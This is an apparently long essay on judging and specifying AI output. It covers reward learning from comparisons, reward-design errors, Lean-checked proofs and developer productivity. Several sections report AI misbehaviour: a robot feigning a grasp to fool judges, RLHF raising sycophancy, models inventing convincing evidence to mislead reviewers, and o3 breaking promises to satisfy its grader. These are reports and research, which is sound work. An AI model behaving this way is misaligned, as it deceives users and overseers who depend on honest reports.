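If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. A difference of zero gives 50 per cent, and a difference of three gives 95 per cent. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how likely each is to win.

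If the person picks clip B, which the model gave only a 27 per cent chance, the program changes the scores to make that choice more likely, raising B's total and lowering A's. The scores depend on what the robot is doing in the clip, so the change also affects every other clip with similar movements, which is why 900 clicks can guide 70 hours of practice.

People sometimes click on the wrong clip, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the 73 per cent prediction to 71 and caps every prediction at 95 per cent. Without this allowance, a single mistake on an easy pair could distort the scores badly. They asked for comparisons rather than ratings because people gave comparisons more consistently, as the research on joint evaluation would suggest.

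A click shows which option someone prefers but not why. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes also asking people which features mattered. If someone chooses one mushroom over another for its colour and shape, they probably don't care about its weight and would make the same choice if the two weights were swapped. The program can add that imaginary comparison to its data. Three features the person ignored would yield seven extra comparisons, one for each combination of swaps. Peng and colleagues found that this method needs fewer comparisons and takes people little extra effort. But it relies on people knowing their reasons. The office workers who overrated urgency when choosing which emails they wanted help with would have caused the program to add false comparisons.

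### Four numbers for a hungry agent

There is evidence beyond the backflip that experts find reward functions hard to write. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to solve a very simple problem. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random about once every ten steps.

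The participants had to choose four numbers: the reward per step for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. A correct answer was 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise. Yet 53 per cent submitted rewards that failed to express the task, meaning that an agent maximising them would do worse at staying fed in at least one layout of the grid.

The most common cause was that people scored each situation by how good it seemed, while the algorithm adds the scores up over time. One participant chose these values:

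| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

This ranking looks sensible because the best situation has the highest score and the worst has the lowest, but if the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that walks to the food earns 0.3 a step on the way, or 2.7. If it then eats for ten steps before thirst returns, it earns 10, and it loses 9 on the walk back, when it is hungry and thirsty. The whole trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 8.4 in the same time.

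Eighty-three per cent of participants judged situations one at a time like this, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. People can know exactly what they want and still make this mistake, because they misunderstand how the algorithm uses the numbers. Comparing clips avoids the mistake because people don't have to choose the numbers.

Participants could train agents and revise their rewards, but this trial and error led some of them to fit the rewards to the algorithm they were using. Among the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a version that did much better with another standard algorithm. Booth and colleagues confirmed this on a larger scale by ranking 5,196 reward functions under two settings for how much future rewards count, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07.

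Judging examples can also help people write a better specification. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. An expert had already compared pairs of clips of the lander, and the participants tried to find weights that matched the expert's preferences. All 11 could see the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six also saw a single score, from −1 to 1, for how well their weights agreed with the expert. With no ties, weights that agree with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs and disagree on the other three score (12 − 3) ÷ 15, or 0.6.

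With this score, people produced weights that led to a successful landing 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent without it. They also found the work less demanding. But the groups were tiny, and the reported spread in the group of five means that one person's lander must have succeeded nearly every time and the other four's almost never. People also still adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the score, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues then had a program learn the reward directly from the comparisons.

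### A hand in front of the camera

Training on comparisons can fail if the reward model doesn't match the person's judgement or if that judgement is wrong.

Christiano and colleagues saw the first kind of failure when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Anyone watching could have seen that something was wrong. The early clips showed an agent that played very differently, so they gave the reward model little information about how to judge the agent once it improved. Asking for new comparisons throughout training largely solves this, because the person can correct the reward model as the agent's behaviour changes.

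New comparisons do not help if the person is mistaken too. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for people to judge. They could do this only because someone had noticed that the robot wasn't grasping the object.

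The robot learned this by trying many movements. People chose the ones that looked like grasping when they compared clips, and training made those movements more common. This did not require the robot to have any idea of a camera or a person. Hovering in front of the object may well have been easier for a clumsy robot than picking it up.

### Why training changes the problem

A judge's random mistakes do limited damage. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of picking the better of two clips, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. A reward model benefits similarly from pooling many judgements of similar clips. But if the camera angle gives each person a 60 per cent chance of picking the worse clip, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time, and collecting more comparisons reinforces the mistake in the reward model.

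Even a shared mistake may matter little if it affects only a few unusual options. Goldberg's models of clinical psychologists rated whichever patients came to the clinic, and no patient was trying to look healthy. Training an AI is different because it optimises against the judge. It searches for whatever scores highest, and an option can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it.

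Suppose someone wrongly believes that a museum in Lisbon opens on Mondays, and asks an AI to plan a visit. Eighty per cent of the AI's ordinary answers correct the mistake, and 18 per cent accept it without comment. The judge rightly prefers the corrections to these. The other 2 per cent accept the mistake so charmingly that the judge prefers them to any correction. The AI writes *n* answers and sends the one the judge rates highest.

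| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer accepts the mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

The chosen answer is wrong if at least one of the *n* is charming, a chance of 1 − 0.98^*n*, or if all of them accept the mistake plainly, a chance of 0.18^*n*. Choosing between two answers is much better than taking the first one, but with 50 answers the selection does far more harm than good, even though the judge has not changed. This judge would look excellent on a test of ordinary answers, since it overrates only two in 100. Accuracy on ordinary answers therefore does not guarantee a good result once an AI starts optimising against the judge.

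In the earlier model of picking the best-looking of *n* options, the judge's errors were spread evenly over good and bad options. Here they are concentrated among the highest-rated answers, which are the ones a long search finds.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove general results of this kind. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on people's judgements, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of the training, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(*β* × score), and the results are rescaled to add up to 100 per cent. The number *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The share of answers that agree with the false belief then changes by

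*p* × (1 − *p*) × (*W*₁ − *W*₀) ÷ *W*

Here *p* is the share of answers that agreed before training. *W*₁ is the average multiplier for agreeing answers, *W*₀ is the average for the rest, and *W* is the average for all answers.

Suppose that in the museum example the judge gives charming answers a score of 4, corrections 1 and plain agreement 0. Agreeing answers have a lower average score (0.4) than corrections, so gentle training with *β* = 0.25 helps slightly, reducing the share of agreeing answers from 20 to 19 per cent. With *β* = 2, the multiplier is about 2,981 for a charming answer and 7.4 for a correction, so the few charming answers outweigh all the rest. *W*₁ is then 299, *W*₀ is 7.4 and *W* is 65.7, and the formula gives an increase of 71 percentage points in the share of agreeing answers, to 91 per cent.

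If a model almost never agrees with false beliefs to begin with, *p* is close to zero and training has little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty for agreement from the learned reward and otherwise changes the training as little as possible. The correction combines evaluation with specification, because somebody has to identify the fault and define it before a program can penalise it.

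### Answers that persuade

The museum example assumes that some wrong answers are very persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more persuasive to real people. It used two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another that wrote short programs.

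The researchers trained the first model in two ways, using a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena or a task-specific one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the second model for passing the two easiest tests of each program. This imitated people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

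People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
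|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely rose. With the task-specific reward model, people made more mistakes than if they had tossed a coin. They used the full three minutes for questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not being lazier.

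After training, the first model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The second wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models were correct more often and misled people far less often. This suggests the flaws in the reward caused the problem.

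The judges had three minutes, too little time for most people to read a typical passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found more serious flaws in the training. The program cut the passages to about a tenth of their usual length before giving them to the model, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. The AI therefore could not learn to answer correctly. The reward models had no access to the passages, so they could not check whether an answer was correct and could reward only persuasiveness.

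Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer language model but cut the passages again, the language model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two kinds of training. Some of the programming problems had also been cut short, but far fewer.

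So the experiment by Wen and colleagues is poor evidence of how often normal training produces misleading answers, but better evidence of what happens when a judge cannot check whether an answer is right. The readers in the study were misled even though they had the passages. The rerun shows that training on human preferences can make a model more truthful when both the model and the judge can find the truth.

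Persuasive language can increase along with satisfaction in other settings too. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared an AI model before and after training on feedback. After training, more than 80 per cent of the model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, far more than before. On the Marketplace test, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

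### The flattering update

The same problem reached ordinary users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the model "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

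The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. It had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automatic tests of the model's behaviour also looked good. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the other test results and released it.

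OpenAI had a written specification that discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release checks measured it. Nobody had specified precisely what the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings measured. Users gave them right after reading an answer, before they could find out whether the advice was good. A family that rates an itinerary before a trip is judging how the week sounds, and an AI trained on thousands of such ratings will learn to write itineraries that sound good. Ratings collected after the trip would also reflect problems such as a tram that didn't run. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is slower to measure and harder to trace back to any one answer.

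The testers who objected were also judging without a rule, and they were right. They had spent much more time with the model than a user who clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. It may also have helped that nobody had trained the model on their opinions. A company that uses one set of judgements as a training reward needs a different set to check whether the training worked.

### Working for the grader

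In all these cases, training could have favoured answers that exploit the judge even if the AI did not know a judge existed. A capable model can also learn to work out what its grader will reward and aim for that directly. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, they will not be able to tell from the model's answers that it is doing this.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that had no safety training. The grader was an automatic program, not a person. They further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty.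 The other copy's documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost.

The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
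|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version gave much more weight to what the grader wanted. In one case it recalled that the leadership regarded any broken promise as a failure, but reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its word, so it broke the promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

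Højmark and colleagues also used preferences that have nothing to do with ethics, such as whether code should have single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law as training went on. When the disagreement was between two of the others, the models' choices changed much less. The trend was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The released o3 did have safety training, so these figures do not describe how it behaves.

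The 9 per cent in the table can be read in two ways. A model that does what its grader rewards will keep its promises if the grader rewards honesty, so a better grader still improves its behaviour. But the same model may stop keeping them if there are signs that nobody is checking or that the grader rewards something else. A person who compares its answers during training cannot tell whether it would stop, because it gives the winning answer either way.

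## Code and proofs: checking by test, by machine and by reading

People who compare an AI's answers can reward mistakes that look convincing. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the work instead, so looking convincing gives a mistake no advantage. But people still have to decide what the computer should check, which takes more effort for some tasks than others.

| Basis for the check | The computer's part | People's part |
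|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Check every step | Confirm that the theorem says what they meant |
| An original program or a set of tests | Compare the results | Choose the original or write the tests |
| Neither | None | Read the work |

### A theorem in three definitions

A Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. The usual method takes about *N* × log *N* operations for *N* samples of the signal. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that the smallest possible number is about *N* × √(log *N*).

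The paper is 41 pages long, and few people could judge it. But it comes with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proof and read only the theorem. According to *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026), the Lean version of the theorem is short and matches the paper. That version defines an operation (a weighted sum of two numbers that are already available), the complexity of a transform (the fewest operations that compute it exactly) and the Fourier transform.

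Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt the proof on a personal computer, which took about four hours. Ikesan confirmed that it had no unfinished parts and assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. These checks matter because authors can leave a gap in a Lean proof to fill in later, or add an assumption that makes the theorem easy. Ikesan also tried an altered theorem with a cube root in place of the square root, and the check rejected it.

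The proof establishes only the theorem, which counts weighted sums and leaves out the time a computer spends moving data. In practice, moving data takes up most of the running time. The possible saving is also limited. With a million samples, log *N* is roughly 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the best possible program would still need between a fifth and a quarter of the usual number of operations. Checking the proof would not correct someone who misreads the theorem as promising faster MRI scans.

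### Writing down the right theorem

By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version that looks right but is false because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

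Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover this mistake, because a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author excluded zero but accidentally required *c* to be smaller than *a*. Then *c*ⁿ is smaller than *a*ⁿ, so the two sides can never be equal, and the proof takes one line. Lean would accept it, and only a person who read the statement would notice that it isn't Fermat's theorem.

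This is a practical problem now that AI produces so many proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of results from an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems and reported that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

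A month later, Xena reported that in about 38 of 290 cases the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper could easily assume so. For example, one paper's main result concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The difference matters because, as *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes, OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error.

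Some theorems also take a lot of reading just to understand. An AI system from Axiom has proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of a large class of mathematical objects. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the system could prove the theorem. If one of them described the wrong group, the list would be missing a group that belongs on it, and the theorem would be false. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that lets in too much, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

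A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating an argument into Lean can change it until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but someone who wants to learn the argument or reuse part of it cannot assume that Lean has checked the written version.

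Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. People can often avoid the hard cases of both problems. For mathematical prose, they can do this by insisting on a statement as short and clear as the one for the Fourier transform.

### Games as their own answer key

A complete description of what a video game does would be very hard to write, but people rebuilding one can compare their version with the original. Programmers write a game as source code, which a program called a compiler turns into the bytes a computer runs. Publishers usually sell only the bytes. In matching decompilation, hobbyists write and revise new source code until the original compiler turns it into exactly the same bytes.

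Decompiling a game of moderate size used to take a group of volunteers years, the administrator of the website decomp.dev recalls in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026). The site closed in October 2026 because AI had made the work so easy that collaboration broke down. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes much of AI's success to being able to compare the result with the original game. An AI agent can change the code, compile it and compare the bytes for hours without anyone grading its attempts. AI also had a head start, since volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the projects it finished.

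The game's makers had, in effect, already written the specification. But many hobbyists rebuild a game to modify it, so they need readable source code, which identical bytes do not guarantee. The compiler discards comments and most names, so clear code and baffling code can produce the same bytes. The administrator of decomp.dev complained that the site's progress counter, meant to motivate volunteers, had turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers game".

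The comparison also doesn't work for a version of the game made for a different kind of machine (a port), because that version needs different bytes. The administrator described some ports that people had rushed out with AI as half-baked and barely functional.

### A program that passes its tests

Most new programs have no original to match, so programmers specify the intended behavior one case at a time by writing tests that pair an input with the output it should produce.

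*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) shows a real bug in a program that splits text into sentences. Suppose the program ends a sentence at every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, and its only test is "Hello. How are you?" It returns two sentences and passes. But it splits "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three sentences, two of which are just an exclamation mark. The programmer can add this case to the tests and change the program to treat a row of marks as one. The new version passes both tests but still splits "Dr. Smith arrived." after "Dr."

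Testing at random can find mistakes that nobody thought of, but it takes many tests. If a program fails on a share *f* of the inputs its users will give it, the chance that *n* inputs drawn at random all pass is

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If a fault affects 1 per cent of inputs, 100 random tests will miss it 37 per cent of the time, and it takes 299 to bring this below 5 per cent. Someone also has to know the right output for each test. Programmers can do better by choosing awkward cases, but a programmer who forgot about abbreviations in the program will probably forget them again in the tests, and an AI that writes both may do the same.

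Passing the tests is also weaker evidence that a program is right when the task is harder. Suppose that right programs always pass and wrong ones pass 10 per cent of the time. If half of an AI's attempts at an easy task are right, 9 per cent of the programs that pass are wrong. If only one in 100 of its attempts at a hard task is right, 91 per cent are wrong. An AI that keeps trying until something passes will appear to finish both tasks, but on the hard one it will probably hand over a wrong program.

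The family could test each Lisbon hotel by checking whether it has a lift. A hotel would pass even if eight steps led from the street to the lift, and someone would have to look at the entrance to discover the steps.

### Nineteen per cent slower

The sentence splitter was one of 246 real tasks in a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The tasks took about two hours on average. Sixteen experienced developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed their tasks in advance, and a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

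The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). When an AI writes the code, the developer's job is to say what it should do and judge the result. If that were much easier than writing the code, the tasks with AI should have taken less time. Developers had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

Becker and colleagues examined 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. When using AI, developers spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and they accepted less than 44 per cent of what it wrote. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up. Checking explains part of the slowdown but probably not all of it, since developers also had to write prompts and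 wait for answers.

These projects suited people better than AI. The developers knew the code so well that they could write more of it fairly easily. The projects also had strict standards, some unwritten, which made it hard to describe good code in a prompt.

METR began a second trial with newer AI tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the true savings are probably larger, because between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

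A later experiment avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours speeding up a script that trains an AI model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This result compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. The task was also easy to check, because people could time the script to see whether a change had made it faster. The gain may be smaller when someone has to read the code to judge whether it is good.

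### More code than anyone can read

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review the work. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

Reading cannot keep up with an increase of that size, even if it is much easier than writing. If an engineer reads code ten times as fast as they wrote it in 2024, reading today's output would still take four and a half times as long as they spent writing code that year. Engineers must therefore either skim or leave most of the checking to tests and other AI systems.

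Reviewers who skim code miss errors. In the study by Wen and colleagues, students had ten minutes per program and accepted many wrong ones, especially after the model had learned in training to pass simple tests. Professional reviewers know their own projects better, but they also have far more code to review.

If reviewing is slow, writing more code may not produce more finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code, but their releases of new software did not increase as much. Checking is one likely bottleneck, though deciding what to build could be another.

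Outsiders have trouble telling how much of the extra code at Anthropic is real progress. METR had access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of the evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

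### Passages or explanations

When people have to check an AI's answer by reading, the AI can choose which supporting material to show them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of supporting material with 162 people, who judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from news articles about threatened animals. One article described a study in which feeding predators reduced their raids on nests from 53 to 22 per cent. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30 per cent on average were wrong. The researchers deliberately included wrong answers because the AI's real answers had all been correct.

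One group could search the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that shared the most important words with the answer. The last group saw only an AI's explanation.

| Material | Time per answer | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 81% | 84% |
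| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 40% | 98% |

The last two columns are estimates derived from the other results and the 30 per cent error rate. The groups' overall accuracy was so similar that the differences could be due to chance, but the groups made very different kinds of mistakes. People who read the explanations accepted nearly everything. They did only 11 points better than someone who approved every answer unread, and they let through more than twice as many errors as people with the full article. They felt just as confident as the other groups.

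The explanations were one-sided because Irons and colleagues asked the AI to justify each answer, right or wrong. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer. An AI that argued both sides might do less harm, but many chatbots explain their own answers in much the same way, and few users ask them for counterarguments.

With the paragraphs, people took over a quarter less time and missed no more errors, but they rejected more right answers. The paragraphs were less useful for answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to the animal, and people judged those best with the full text. So to check a single fact, such as whether a hotel has a lift, the family should ask the AI for the sentence on the hotel's website rather than an explanation of why the hotel would suit the grandmother.

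### Critics and their false alarms

Long proofs without a Lean version are especially slow to read. Mathematicians and reviewers spent more than 500 hours checking the 200 AI solutions in *Hard2Verify*, or about two and a half hours each. Those solutions were to competition problems, and research papers take longer. OpenAI's October release included a method for multiplying large numbers that was faster than most experts had thought possible. David Harvey, who had helped find the previous best method, studied the paper and wrote about it in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026). Two weeks after the release, he had "not checked most of the details" but thought the result plausible, and he had relied on long discussions with Claude to understand it.

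An AI can also act as a critic by pointing out mistakes to the reader. This is safer than an explanation that defends the answer, because the reader can check the passage in question and see whether the mistake is real. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five of them, and all five were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in a section that its author had long had doubts about.

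Five reports are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If one report in three were false, all five would still be correct 13 per cent of the time. It is also unclear how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

Earlier AI critics raised false alarms more often. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise AI-written code. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it reported more bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Here, people improved the result by rejecting bad criticisms, which is easier than finding the bugs.

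An AI checker may raise few false alarms because it approves almost every step, as some did in *Hard2Verify*. The paper's reported scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98 per cent of the correct steps but caught only about 14 per cent of the wrong ones. GPT-5, the best checker in the study, was much better, but the share of errors it missed and the share of correct steps it rejected still added up to 27 percentage points. Newer models do better than both, but anyone choosing a checker still needs to know separately how often it misses errors and how often it rejects correct steps.

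Even a good critic will raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 steps in a long proof are wrong, and a critic catches 90 per cent of the wrong steps and objects to 5 per cent of the correct ones. It will flag nine wrong steps and about 50 correct ones. Checking 59 steps is far less work than checking 1,000. But a reviewer who finds that five objections out of six are mistaken may start to dismiss them without looking, and so miss the real errors.

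## Research ideas and alignment research: judging work before its results are known

A research proposal is harder to judge than a proof, because its worth depends on an experiment that nobody has run yet, while a wrong step in a proof is already on the page. Someone still has to choose which proposals to pursue, since carrying out all of them would take far too long, especially when an AI can write thousands.

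### Choosing among one's own ideas

The advertising executive Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, taught that quantity breeds quality, because people who write down every idea they can think of will have more good ones to choose from. Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tested whether people then choose the good ones. Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe published the main experiment as *Productivity is not enough* (2006).

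Forty-two groups of three students at the University of Amsterdam listed ways to improve teaching in the psychology department, then picked the four they thought best. Members worked together in 22 of the groups. In the other 20 they worked alone, and Rietzschel pooled their ideas afterwards. A trained rater scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and for feasibility. Using hypnosis to help students concentrate counted as highly original, and teaching in smaller groups as highly unoriginal.

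Three people working alone produced 57 ideas on average, 13 of them good, meaning above average on both scales. Three people working together produced 27, four of them good. But the two kinds of group chose favourites of about the same quality, and neither did reliably better than a random draw from its own list. The number of good ideas a group produced was almost uncorrelated with the originality (0.02) and feasibility (0.09) of its favourites. The students were still happy with their choices and rated them at about 7 out of 9.

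Rietzschel had presented the task as one about creativity but had not said how to choose. Video recordings showed that many discussions were about complaints about particular classes and teachers. To test whether clearer instructions would help, Rietzschel gave 30 other students lists from the first experiment and told half of the students to choose by originality and feasibility. The rest, who were told only to pick "the best" ideas, said they had relied on feasibility a good deal (3.6 out of 5) and on originality very little (1.7). Students given the clearer instructions said they had relied on originality much more (3.8), but the ideas they chose were no more original.

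In later experiments by Rietzschel and others, people chose more original ideas when told outright to select creative or original ones, but they were less satisfied with their choices, which also scored lower for effectiveness. Asking people to rate the ideas, or to rule some out, made no difference. *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, by Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, again found that people chose more creative ideas only when the instructions emphasised creativity. Using intuition may also help. The University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas* (2020) describes two experiments in which people who chose intuitively picked more original ideas than people who deliberated, and did better than chance. Their choices were no more useful, however.

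*Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) reviews this research and concludes that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones. That preference may be sensible, since a student who has to sit through the lectures may get more out of smaller classes than out of hypnosis. The students chose no better than chance by a standard of creativity that they mostly did not share. Nobody tried the ideas, so it is unknown which would have improved the teaching.

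### Scores before and after the experiment

Two studies of AI-written research ideas supply this missing step. In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or the AI had written each one.

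The reviewers gave the AI's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the AI's ideas and 4.68 for the researchers'. The researchers may not have offered their best ideas, since most had thought of theirs on the spot and, on average, they placed it in the top 43 per cent of ideas they had worked on.

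There were already signs that these scores meant little. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half and found that the two halves agreed on which ideas were among the best and which among the worst 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two large conferences agreed 66 and 72 per cent of the time. The overall score also correlated at 0.73 with novelty but only 0.10 with feasibility. The reviewers, who would not have to carry out the proposals, gave feasibility almost no weight, whereas the Amsterdam students, who were choosing changes to teaching they knew, had leaned towards what was feasible.

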